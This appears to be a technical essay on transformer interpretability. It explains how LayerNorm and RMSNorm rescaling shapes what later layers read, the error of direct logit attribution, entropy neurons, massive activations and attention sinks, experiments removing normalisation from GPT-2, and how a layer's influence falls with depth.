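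$$\text{LN}(r+c)-\text{LN}(r) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sigma}\left[\,Pc-\hat{x}\,\frac{\hat{x}\cdot c}{d}\,\right].$$

The factor $1/\sigma$ divides by the current scale, so a small write has less effect in a long stream than in a short one. $Pc$ is the write after centring. The last term is the change in scale, $(\hat{x}\cdot c)/d$, multiplied by the existing copy $\hat{x}$. It is subtracted because a larger scale shrinks that copy. Since $\hat{x}$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, this term is also the part of $c$ along the stream. Normalisation therefore removes the parts of a small write that lie along the all-ones direction and along the stream, and divides the rest by $\sigma$.

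*Transforming Rank* (2026) likewise separates these steps into a rescaling and a projection that deletes directions. LayerNorm's projection deletes both directions, while RMSNorm's deletes only the direction of the stream. Treating the scale as a constant when taking the derivative keeps the division but deletes no direction, and the paper uses this version as a control to study the two steps separately. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) proves that the derivative multiplies the length of a small write by at most $1/\sigma$. With a scale of 2, for example, a small write of length 0.1 changes the normalised copy by at most about 0.05.

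The formula for single entries, which *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) proves for RMSNorm, makes the side effects easy to see:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{\hat{x}_i\hat{x}_j}{d}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. If we add 0.1 to the first entry of $r$ and nothing to the others, the first entry of the copy rises by about 0.0375, and each of the other three moves 0.0125 closer to zero. A write to one coordinate thus affects the reading of all the coordinates that aren't zero.

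The approximation fails for the added neuron. Because $c$ is at right angles to $r$, $\hat{x}\cdot c$ is zero and the formula predicts no change in the scale. The scale does grow, but only through the term $\sigma_c^2$, which the approximation omits. The formula therefore predicts a reading of 1 for $u$, when the true value is 0.707, and no change in the reading of $w$, which falls by 0.293. The approximation is much closer for a write one tenth as large. The predicted reading of $u$ is then 0.1 and the true one is 0.0995, while the reading of $w$ falls only from 1 to 0.995.

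Attribution patching, a common interpretability method, relies on such a first-order approximation of the whole model. It uses gradients to estimate how replacing an activation with its value on another text would change the output. Researchers had suspected that normalisation caused much of the method's error. Baroni and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-2 small with a version they had fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm. On 480 prompts, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. Other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the activation functions, are therefore the more likely cause, at least when patching replaces the entire stream at a token, as it did in this test.

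### Writes along the stream

Suppose a component writes (1, 1, −1, −1), which is parallel to $r$, instead of $c$. The stream becomes (3, 3, −3, −3) and its scale rises from 2 to 3. The normalised copy is still (1, 1, −1, −1), so no reading changes. In the exact formula, the write adds as much to the copy as the rescaling takes away. Epsilon causes a small deviation, and *Placing Degree Scales After LayerNorm* (2026) proves an upper bound on it. With the numbers above, gains of 1 and an epsilon of 0.00001, the deviation is less than three millionths. A write that points in the opposite direction to the stream, and is longer than the stream, would reverse the sign of every entry in the copy.

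A parallel write changes no reading at first, but it reduces the effect of later writes. If the added neuron now writes $c$ to the longer stream, the total is (5, 1, −1, −5), with a scale of 3.61. The reading of $u$ is then 0.555, compared with 0.707 without the parallel write. The reading of $w$ is 0.832 instead of 0.707, so $c$ also reduces the reading of the stream's earlier content by less.

Later components cannot compensate for the stream's greater length, because their input is unchanged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calls this "layernorm blindness" and warns that a long stream can overshadow their writes. The paper considers this blindness as a possible cause of layers correcting the output of earlier ones, but finds that it doesn't fully explain the pattern. The pattern is stronger in Gemma 2, even though that model's extra normalisation of each layer's output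 should make the stream's length more predictable.

### From one layer to the next

So far, the changes concern only what later components read. Once their readings change, these components usually write something different too.

Suppose a later neuron has input weights $w$, a bias of −0.8 and a ReLU activation function, which turns negative inputs into zero. Before the addition, its input is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so it is active. Afterwards, its input is 0.707 − 0.8 = −0.093, so it switches off, even though its virtual weight from the added neuron is zero. A neuron with the same bias and input weights $2u$ would switch on. In a gated neuron, the scale divides both readings. If the scale grows by a factor of 1.41 and the neuron reads nothing from $c$, each reading falls to 71% of its earlier value, and a strongly active neuron loses about half its activation.

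A write can also alter a later head's queries, keys or values, and Elhage and colleagues call these routes Q-, K- and V-composition. Suppose a head at a later token divides its attention between the example token and one other. The other token has a score of 3, and the example token's score is four times its reading along $w$. The added neuron lowers the example token's score from 4 to 2.83, so its attention weight after the softmax drops from 73% to 46%.

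Many recent models normalise queries and keys a second time before taking their dot products. If a head's key weights read nothing from $c$, its keys only become shorter, and the second normalisation restores their length. The values aren't normalised again, so the head still copies less from the token. If the key weights do read $c$, the keys change direction, which also changes the attention weights.

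Attention also carries the change to other tokens. The example token's query affects only what that token receives, but heads at later tokens use its keys and values. What those heads write to the later tokens' streams therefore changes, which changes the LayerNorm scale there, and the process repeats in the next layer. In a model that generates text from left to right, the change doesn't affect earlier tokens.

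Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations*, measured this spread in a video generator, Wan2.1-1.3B. One of the 1,536 coordinates in its stream has an extremely large value, which inflates the scale as a long write at right angles to everything else would. They changed this value at selected tokens in block 9 and measured the writes in block 10, over 100 pairs of generated videos. Setting it to zero increased the writes at those tokens to 1.3–1.5 times their usual size. Setting it to 2.5 times the largest value found at any video token reduced them to 0.50 times their usual size for attention and 0.52 times for the MLP.

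At unaltered tokens inside the frames, attention writes rose by 7% in the first case and fell by 11% in the second, while MLP writes barely changed. This fits the mechanism, since an MLP in the next block processes only its own token. Tokens in this model attend to one another in both directions, so the change could also reach earlier tokens. The altered coordinate is an extreme case, and a typical neuron's write would have a much smaller effect.

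In *Beyond Importance*, Guo, Du and Chen (2026) investigated how much of a write's influence on the output comes through changes in later writes. They tested the first MLP of GPT-2 small on factual recall, replacing its write at the last token of a prompt with its write from another prompt. With a write taken from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", the right answer to "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" fell from first to 95th place. They then repeated such swaps while holding the late layers' writes at the same token to their original values. The swapped write could still reach the output through the residual stream, but the late layers could no longer respond to it.

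Over 500 pairs of prompts, this removed 82% of the swap's effect, measured as the squared change in the score margin between the right answer and a wrong one. Late MLPs alone accounted for 57 percentage points, late attention alone for 17, and the two jointly for 8. The first MLP's output therefore acts mainly by changing what the late layers write. This share is probably smaller for components in later layers, because fewer layers follow them.

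Similar methods can isolate other routes. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) fixes the attention weights in every head from the altered block onward to their values from an unaltered run. The part of the effect that disappears ran through the attention weights. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) isolates the rescaling by recording every LayerNorm divisor in a normal run of GPT-2 small, removing a set of important attention heads, and running the model again with the recorded divisors. Some other heads normally contribute more after this removal. With the recorded divisors, they kept 81% of that increase, so the rescaling accounted for about a fifth of it.

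### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues compute a component's direct effect, which passes through no later head or MLP, by subtracting its write from the stream after the last layer and comparing the scores with and without it. If $r$ is now the rest of that final stream and $U$ the unembedding, the direct effect is

$$\text{DE}(c) = \text{LN}(r+c)\,U-\text{LN}(r)\,U.$$

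This includes the rescaling in the final normalisation, but not the changes in later writes. Calculating it requires a separate normalisation for every component.

Direct logit attribution is a cheaper approximation. It keeps the scale from the full run and multiplies each write separately by the unembedding:

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \frac{Pc}{\sigma_{r+c}}\,U.$$

With the scale fixed, the attributions add up to the output score, apart from a constant due to biases, so the method is convenient for dividing a score among components. Suppose the stream in the example is the final one and $w$ and $u$ are the unembedding vectors of two tokens. Each token then has a score of 0.707.

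| Component | Attribution on $w$ | Direct effect on $w$ | Attribution on $u$ | Direct effect on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.354 | 0 | 0.354 | 0 |
| Head | 0.354 | 0.391 | −0.354 | −0.242 |
| Added neuron | 0 | −0.293 | 0.707 | 0.707 |

Direct logit attribution attributes none of the score on $w$ to the added neuron, but removing the neuron raises that score by 0.293. It attributes half of the score to the embedding, but removing the embedding changes nothing, because the remaining stream, (2, 0, 0, −2), is half of the full stream and LayerNorm turns both into the same vector. The attributions on $w$ add up to the score apart from rounding, while the direct effects add up to only 0.098. The attributions describe how the writes make up one fixed total and don't predict the effect of removing a write.

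The frozen-scale approximation holds $\sigma$ at a recorded value, and researchers also use it inside the model. *DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing the steps of a computation in an image generator, fixes both the LayerNorm divisors and the attention weights at their recorded values. The resulting substitute for attention matches the original to within rounding error on the recorded input. On a changed input, the original's scales and attention weights would change, while the substitute would keep using the recorded ones.

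Even with scales recorded at every layer, it is difficult to compare the importance of paths through different layers. Elhage and colleagues treat each scale as a variable weight on all the paths that pass through its normalisation, so paths through different layers have different weights.

*IG-Lens* (2026) lets the normalisation scale vary when it divides the output among layers. It moves the stream from one layer's value to the next in many small steps, applies the normalisation at every step, and adds up the resulting changes in the output probability. The layers' shares add up to the total change in probability.

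### When a fixed scale is harmless

Subtracting the two definitions gives the error of direct logit attribution exactly:

$$\text{DE}(c)-\text{DLA}(c) = \left(\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_{r+c}}-1\right)\text{LN}(r)\,U.$$

The error is the relative change in how strongly the output reads the rest of the stream, times the score that the rest would produce by itself. It is zero if the write leaves the scale unchanged, or if the rest of the stream contributes nothing to the score, as with $u$ for the added neuron. It is small if the write is short and nearly at right angles to the stream, provided the rest's score isn't very large compared with the write's own contribution. For a difference between two tokens' scores, only the rest's contribution to that difference matters, so much of the error can cancel if the rest contributes about equally to both scores.

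Chlenski and colleagues found small rescaling effects when they deleted single sentences from the prompts of yes-or-no questions. In a representative pair of models, the changes passing through the final RMSNorm were small and differed unpredictably between the two. These results come from changing the input, though, and removing a component can change the scale by a different amount.

Comparing components at the same token is also safer than comparing them across tokens. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) ranks attention heads by their contribution to the next token and leaves out the final normalisation's derivative, including the factor $1/\sigma$. In the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models it studies, this derivative acts almost like one common factor at each generated token. A common factor rescales all the heads' scores at that token without changing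 their order.

Even a short write can make direct logit attribution inaccurate when the output score is large. Suppose the rest of the stream gives a token a score of 20, and a write raises the scale by 1%. Dividing by the larger scale lowers the score by about 0.2. If the write itself contributes 0.1, direct logit attribution gives an increase of 0.1, but the direct effect is a decrease of about 0.1. Such cases help explain how the average error that Baroni and colleagues measured for attention heads in GPT-2 small could reach about half the size of the direct effects.

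## Do trained models make use of the rescaling itself?

A component can affect a model's output by changing the scale σ, even if no later component reads what it writes. If training produces components that work mainly in this way, rescaling is part of how the model computes, not just a side effect. The best candidates are a small group of neurons in the last layer and a few very large values in the residual stream. However, an experiment that replaced σ with a constant throughout GPT-2 made the model only slightly worse, which is evidence against these candidates.

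### Entropy neurons

The unembedding of GPT-2 Small turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, but about a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream contribute almost nothing directly to those scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found these directions with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix's input space into perpendicular directions and shows how strongly the matrix scales each one. Sorted from largest to smallest, the strengths fall to nearly zero at about the 755th direction. A few neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons, write almost entirely to the directions with near-zero strength.

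Their output rows are unusually long even though weight decay pulls weights towards zero throughout training, so the rows probably do something useful. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after the last MLP, so a write into the space the unembedding doesn't read can affect the output only through σ. A long write raises σ, which shrinks all the scores by the same factor. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the softmax spreads the probability more evenly. Entropy measures this spread, so higher entropy means a less confident model.

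The added neuron in the four-number example behaves like this if the vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). All three are at right angles to the neuron's output row, (1, −1, 1, −1).

| Token | Score without the neuron | Score with it | Probability without | Probability with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.83 | 87.9% | 79.5% |
| B | 2 | 1.41 | 11.9% | 19.3% |
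| C | −2 | −1.41 | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Direct logit attribution would give this neuron a contribution of zero to every score.

Stolfo and colleagues measured how much of a real neuron's effect passes through σ by replacing the neuron's activation with its average value. They did this with the final σ free to change and again with σ held at its original value, each time recording the change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. Holding σ fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

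About 80% of entropy neurons' effect passes through σ in GPT-2 Small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% does in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Llama-2-7B uses RMSNorm, so the mechanism doesn't depend on LayerNorm's centring. Differences in training may explain some of the variation between models. Of two versions of Pythia-160M, the one trained with dropout had a more pronounced unread space.

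These neurons' activations also depend on the text, which a constant offset would not explain. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. Models predict such copies very confidently with the help of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. During the copy, they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its average activation in the original passage. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. For repeated phrases in natural text, the drop was at most 20%. When they forced the most important induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4.

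On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents very large losses where it is confidently wrong. The net benefit seems small. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues set the three strongest entropy neurons to their average values, which lowered the entropy by just over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%.

### Massive activations

A few coordinates of the stream reach hundreds or thousands of times the usual size at the first token of a text, and sometimes at full stops and line breaks. Researchers call these values massive activations. They depend much more on a token's position than on its meaning. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that 99.65% of the tokens in Llama-2-7B's vocabulary produce them when placed first.

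One or two early layers write these values, and the additive stream preserves them. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the MLP in layer 7 introduces them, and the MLPs in the last two layers cancel them by writing large values of opposite sign. The layers in between typically write values 100 to 1,000 times smaller in the affected coordinates, so the large values change little.

Suppose a stream has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest about 1 in size. RMSNorm then divides every coordinate by about 15.7. The large coordinate becomes 63.9, close to the maximum possible 64, and the others shrink to about 0.064. The next layer's input then contains almost nothing that distinguishes this token from others. In real models, the few large coordinates also keep nearly the same ratios to one another at every token that has them, so the normalised vectors are almost identical, with cosine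 similarities close to 1.

When a vector hardly varies with the text, the key weights of later heads turn it into nearly the same key every time. Many heads give that key most of their attention when no other token is relevant, which makes its token an attention sink. Rescaling contributes to the sink by shrinking the rest of the token's content.

Attention sinks can form without massive activations, however. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training runs of a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, in which only the normalisation differed:

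| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each attention or MLP step (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also on each step's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| On the output, and on queries and keys only at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh, which squashes each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better, and the sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are. Normalising the outputs limits the size of each write, which prevents extreme values from building up. DynamicTanh has no shared divisor, so a huge coordinate can't shrink the others. In all three variants, the massive activations largely vanished, but the sinks remained and perplexity hardly changed. Pre-norm models thus use the divisor to form attention sinks, but other models form them in other ways.

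### Outliers as a rescaling device

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, argue more generally that extreme values exist mainly to rescale everything else. Their evidence includes a second kind of outlier, the residual sink, a fixed coordinate that stays large at almost every token.

The learned gains support this view. In one of their models, coordinate 304 is a residual sink. Most of the gains that RMSNorm applies after the division are close to 1, but the gain for coordinate 304 goes as low as 0.004. The coordinate therefore counts in full towards σ, but the gain removes nearly all of it from what the layer reads. An entropy neuron's output also has a large effect on σ and is read very weakly, but in its case the weak reading is due to the unembedding, not the gain.

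Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters, trained on 120 billion tokens. Capping the stream's values at 100 made training diverge. With a cap of 1,000, training finished, but the loss spiked frequently and ended 0.006 higher. With DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm, training diverged at the usual learning rate, and the best run's final loss was 0.259 higher.

The gap shrank when the DynamicTanh model had other ways to rescale. Gates that multiply the attention output by learned, text-dependent factors reduced it to 0.084, and further gates after each DynamicTanh reduced it to 0.018. Each gap is measured against an RMSNorm model with comparable gates. Gates also reduced the outliers in models that kept RMSNorm. In a model with attention gates, adding a gate after every RMSNorm lowered the largest activation from 2,800 to 430 and the loss by 0.006. Another variant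 multiplied each coordinate by a learned constant before RMSNorm, so that a modest value in the stream could still have a large effect on σ. The largest activation in that model was 640.

These results make it likely that outliers cause rescaling, but they are weaker evidence that the rescaling improves the model. If rescaling were what helped, a gate with a single factor per token should give most of the benefit, because σ is also one number per token. Such a gate reduced the residual sinks about as much as the full version, but the model performed about the same as the baseline. The improvement came from gates with a separate factor for each coordinate, which can scale coordinates by different amounts in a way that a change in σ cannot.

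The large penalty for DynamicTanh also conflicts with the 7-billion-parameter runs, where DynamicTanh did no harm. Learning rates may account for part of the difference. The 7-billion-parameter models all used a peak rate of 0.0003. Qiu and colleagues used 0.0043 for their RMSNorm baseline, but their ungated DynamicTanh model converged only at 0.0005. Normalisation may therefore be most valuable for fast training. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not investigate why models need rescaling.

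One possible reason is that a large σ at a token also weakens the gradient, the signal used to adjust the network's weights in training, as it passes back through that token. This happens because the derivative of normalisation contains the factor 1/σ. The effect is more useful at the first token than at others, because the first token receives gradients from all the later tokens that attend to it. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, tested the relation between σ and the gradient by deleting large coordinates at the sink token one at a time. The product of the gradient's size and σ stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, whichever coordinate they deleted. Deleting the largest one changed σ by only about 5%.

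The token's total size therefore seems to matter more than any individual coordinate. McClendon and colleagues found further evidence for this in a model with 51 million parameters. They enlarged either the largest coordinate alone or the 16 largest together, raising σ equally in both cases. Further training then removed similar shares of the excess, 73% and 71%. Which coordinates grow also depends on chance, since three runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds had none of their three largest coordinates in common. The 5% figure may not apply to fully trained models, though, because a few coordinates in the finished Pythia models are far larger than the rest, whereas the sizes in the 51-million-parameter model form a continuum.

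If the main benefit is to the gradients, a finished model might do well without massive activations even though they helped to train it.

### Replacing the divisor with a constant

To test how well trained models can do without a variable σ, Baroni and colleagues replaced it with a constant in every LayerNorm of all four GPT-2 sizes. They kept the centring, gain and bias, but these can be folded into the neighbouring weights, so the resulting models have no normalisation that depends on the input.

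Replacing every σ with a constant at once damaged the models beyond repair, so the researchers made the replacements gradually while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training data. They set each constant to the average of σ over all tokens at the time of replacement. They started with the normalisations before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then replaced σ in those that feed the queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. An extra loss term penalised differences in σ between tokens at this final normalisation.

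For GPT-2 Small, the first replacement came at step 20, and the others followed every two or three steps until step 104. Fine-tuning ended at step 300, after about 160 million tokens. GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters but needed only 2.6 times as many tokens.

As a control, they fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with its LayerNorms intact. The losses on held-out OpenWebText were:

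| Model | Control with LayerNorm | Constant divisor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | +0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | +0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | +0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | +0.025 |

With constant divisors, perplexity is about 7% higher for Small and 2.6% higher for XL. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap, so a variable σ seems to provide a small, lasting benefit.

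The rescaling also seems to protect against unusual input. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the altered XL model had an average loss of 130, compared with 2.47 for its control. Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the high average. They contained tabs, form feeds or other character combinations that do not occur in OpenWebText, and the loss at single tokens reached the millions. This is probably because a constant divisor doesn't limit the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, so one badly handled token can produce enormous scores. On a version of the Pile without such sequences, the altered model's loss was only 0.017 higher than the control's.

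#### Confidence and the first token

The entropy neurons in the altered models kept their large output weights but lost their effect. Setting the three strongest in the altered GPT-2 Medium to their average activations no longer changed the loss or the entropy. This confirms that their outputs have almost no direct effect on the logits through the unembedding, and that they had affected the model's predictions through σ.

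The altered GPT-2 Medium was also more confident than the original, with an average entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86, and less well calibrated. Its calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right, was 0.034. The paper gives the original's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, since the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. The error therefore nearly doubled. In GPT-2 XL, it rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

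Losing the entropy neurons doesn't fully explain these changes. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the control version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched the altered model's, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. Fine-tuning can also raise confidence by itself. In GPT-2 XL, entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.358 in the control, but only to 2.381 in the altered model.

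In the versions of GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. With constant divisors, it stays between about 300 and 500. The extra loss term encourages this change, but the change also appeared in runs without that term. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so most attention sinks remained, as they did in the 7-billion-parameter models without massive activations.

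#### The error of direct logit attribution

These models also show how much error a frozen scale introduces. Baroni and colleagues computed the direct effect of every attention head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences, and compared it with the estimate from direct logit attribution. The estimate's average error was 49% of the average size of the direct effects in the original model and 58% in the control. With constant divisors, the error was exactly 0%, as it must be mathematically. Constant divisors did not make attribution patching more accurate.

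An error of 49% is compatible with the finding that a fixed σ makes no significant difference for random neurons, because the two experiments measure different things. Rescaling multiplies all the scores, and a shift shared by all tokens doesn't affect the softmax, so a large error in one raw score can leave the loss almost unchanged. A whole head can also write a longer vector than a typical neuron, and so change σ more.

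### Use without need

A trained model can use σ even if it could have done nearly as well without it. Entropy neurons and the failure after removing every σ at once both indicate that the original GPT-2 models depend on a variable divisor. Fine-tuning changed their weights, so the altered models show only that different weights can mostly make up for the loss of a variable σ. The altered models also still divide by a constant of the right size, so the small differences in loss measure the benefit of letting σ vary from token to token, not the benefit of keeping the stream at a suitable scale.

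GPT-2 dates from 2019 and has at most 1.5 billion parameters, so it matters whether the results hold for other designs. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model about the size of GPT-2 Small, but with an attention function and neurons different from GPT-2's. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087. The true increase may be larger, because the modified model received 5,000 extra training steps that the comparison model did not.

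In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) trained RMSNorm models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple children's stories and gradually turned each RMSNorm into a fixed scaling during training. Doing this to every RMSNorm except the one before the unembedding raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%, and doing it to all of them raised the loss by 0.8% to 1.8%. The largest model is about a fiftieth of the size of GPT-2 XL, so the effect on loss in a large RMSNorm model is uncertain.

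The last normalisation was the hardest to remove. While it is in place, lengthening the final vector doesn't change the scores, so it can't lower the loss. With a fixed scaling, lengthening the vector scales up every score. Once the correct token has the highest score, this raises its probability and lowers the loss, so training keeps lengthening the vector and the model becomes ever more confident. Kanavalau and colleagues prevented this with a penalty that pulls σ towards a fixed target.

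## How does a component's influence depend on its depth and on where normalisation sits?

In a pre-norm model, the norm of the residual stream usually grows from layer to layer. Each layer divides the stream by its scale before using it, so a vector of a given length changes the next layer's normalised input less if it is added late. Placing the normalisation elsewhere changes this pattern, as well as how the rest of the model is affected when one component adds nothing to the stream.

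### Why the stream grows

A short calculation by Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, explains the growth. Suppose $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1. The squared length of the sum is the sum of the squared lengths, plus twice the dot product of every pair. The dot products average zero, which leaves

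$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c_1+\dots+c_L\rVert^2 = L.$$

After $L$ layers, the stream's length is therefore about $\sqrt{L}$, or 10 after 100 layers. The second layer's write is as long as the stream it is added to, while the 101st layer's write is a tenth as long as the stream at that point.

Writes that point partly along the stream lengthen it faster. If each write has length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with the stream it joins, 100 writes give a length of about 17. If they all point the same way, the length is 100. The Kimi Team's report *Attention Residuals* (2026) describes growth proportional to $L$, as aligned writes would produce. Figliolia and Millidge (2026) say in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* that alignment is especially likely early in training, because each layer computes its write from the stream itself.

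In the four-number example, suppose $r$ is ten times longer, (20, 20, −20, −20), with a scale of 20. The added neuron still writes $c$ = (2, −2, 2, −2), which raises the scale to 20.1. Now $c$ adds 0.0995 to the reading of $u$ instead of 0.707, and the reading of $w$ falls by 0.5% instead of 29%. The neuron would need an activation of 20 instead of 2 to bring the reading of $u$ back to 0.707.

The last normalisation divides all writes by the same number, so two equal writes, one early and one late, get the same direct logit attribution. But the early write has more influence on other components, because the layers just after it read it while the stream's norm is still small. Its strength after normalisation then falls as the norm grows.

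Late layers could compensate by writing longer vectors, but weight decay penalises the larger weights they would need. Franke and colleagues suspect that models compensate through the normalisation's learned gains instead. Figliolia and Millidge point out that, because of layernorm blindness, a layer can adjust only to the stream length of an average token. Its writes are too weak where the stream is unusually long and too strong where it is unusually short.

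Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, measured the growth in variance in a Llama-style model with 130 million parameters. After 10,000 training steps, the variance in the last layer had reached about 175, or a scale of about 13. They blame this growth for the weakness of late layers, which they call the curse of depth. Their proof allows anything from linear to exponential growth in the variance, and the linear case matches the $\sqrt{L}$ calculation. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared pre-norm models of equal width and different depths. The deeper models ended with a higher variance and made less use of their layers.

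### Relative contribution in Llama 3.1 70B

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied how much each layer changes the stream in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten random grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The study divided the length of each layer's write by the length of the stream it joined. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. The $\sqrt{L}$ calculation predicts a smooth decline, so the stream's growth alone doesn't explain the sudden drop.

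The direction of the writes changed at about the same depth. The first layer's write was nearly at right angles to the stream, and the writes of the layers just after it mostly had positive cosines with the stream. The remaining layers of the first half tended to have negative cosines, so they removed some of what the stream contained. From the middle onwards, the cosines were positive again. Normalisation cancels the part of a write that lies along the stream, so these late writes change what later layers read even less than their length suggests. However, Csordás and colleagues caution that when a write erases one feature and adds another, the cosine doesn't reveal the addition.

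One study tested how layers depend on each other by running each prompt twice, skipping one layer the second time. It measured the relative change in every later layer's write and took the largest change over all tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly affected later writes, while skipping one in the second half had little effect. Late layers were still about as important as early ones for the output probabilities. They mostly adjust the prediction directly rather than produce information for other layers to use.

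In a variant of the test, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only at tokens up to a chosen position and measured the change only at later tokens. Layers in the second half then had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. They also used the logit lens, which applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the stream after each layer. Its predictions began to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the write ratio drops. The second half therefore seems to work mainly on predicting the next token from the current position.

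Ten maths problems are a small sample, and a layer that matters only for another task, such as translation, would appear to contribute little to them. The 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 showed a similar drop. In the Qwen 3 models, which are also pre-norm, the contributions of late layers fell less. All the layers of Qwen 3 32B contributed, and the early ones mattered less than the late ones. The sharp drop is therefore not a general feature of pre-norm models.

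### Fine adjustment or waste?

Small writes by late layers might be useful corrections to a nearly finished prediction, or they might mean that half the model contributes little for the compute it uses. Csordás and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They found no sign that harder problems use more layers, testing 20 examples for each difficulty level of a maths benchmark and for each number of reasoning steps in a set of multi-step questions. They also trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model does the same computation in smaller steps.

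Sun and colleagues removed single layers from several pre-norm models, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. For many layers after the 18th, removal reduced accuracy only slightly. This is weak evidence that those layers are useless, because a model's answer stays correct as long as it still ranks the right option first. Csordás and colleagues note that in earlier studies, removing layers hurt performance on mathematics much more.

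Depth still improves models, which is evidence that the added layers are not wasted. Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after controlling for width. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many similar layers average out one another's errors. If so, a late layer can be nearly interchangeable with its neighbours and still lower the loss a little, although a design that combined layers step by step might gain more from the same number of layers.

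If dilution wastes late layers, a model that counteracts it should reach a lower loss. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised copy in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. With this scaling, their 7-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.50 instead of 2.69 after 20 billion training tokens, which is fewer than three per parameter. The perplexity of a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 17.02 to 15.71. In the 130-million-parameter model, the method kept the last layer's variance to about 25, and removing deep layers did more damage than it did without the scaling. *IMU-1* (2026), a report on a small language model, adopts the method.

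It is less clear that the improvement comes from stronger late layers. The factor $1/\sqrt{l}$ is constant within each layer, so the gains or input weights can absorb it, and an ordinary pre-norm model can represent exactly the same functions. The method can therefore only change how training proceeds. Starting with smaller weights in part of each MLP alone gave 71% of the perplexity improvement at 130 million parameters and 60% at 250 million.

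LayerNorm Scaling also does not make late writes relatively longer at the start of training. If a layer's write is proportional to its input, layer $l$ writes a vector of length $1/\sqrt{l}$. After 100 such writes, the stream has a length of 2.3, and the last write is 4.4% of that, compared with 10% without the scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested the method with three measures and found no improvement in the use of depth. Instead, the scaling shifted computation towards earlier layers. LayerNorm Scaling may still be a good training method, but Sun and colleagues' explanation for its success is doubtful.

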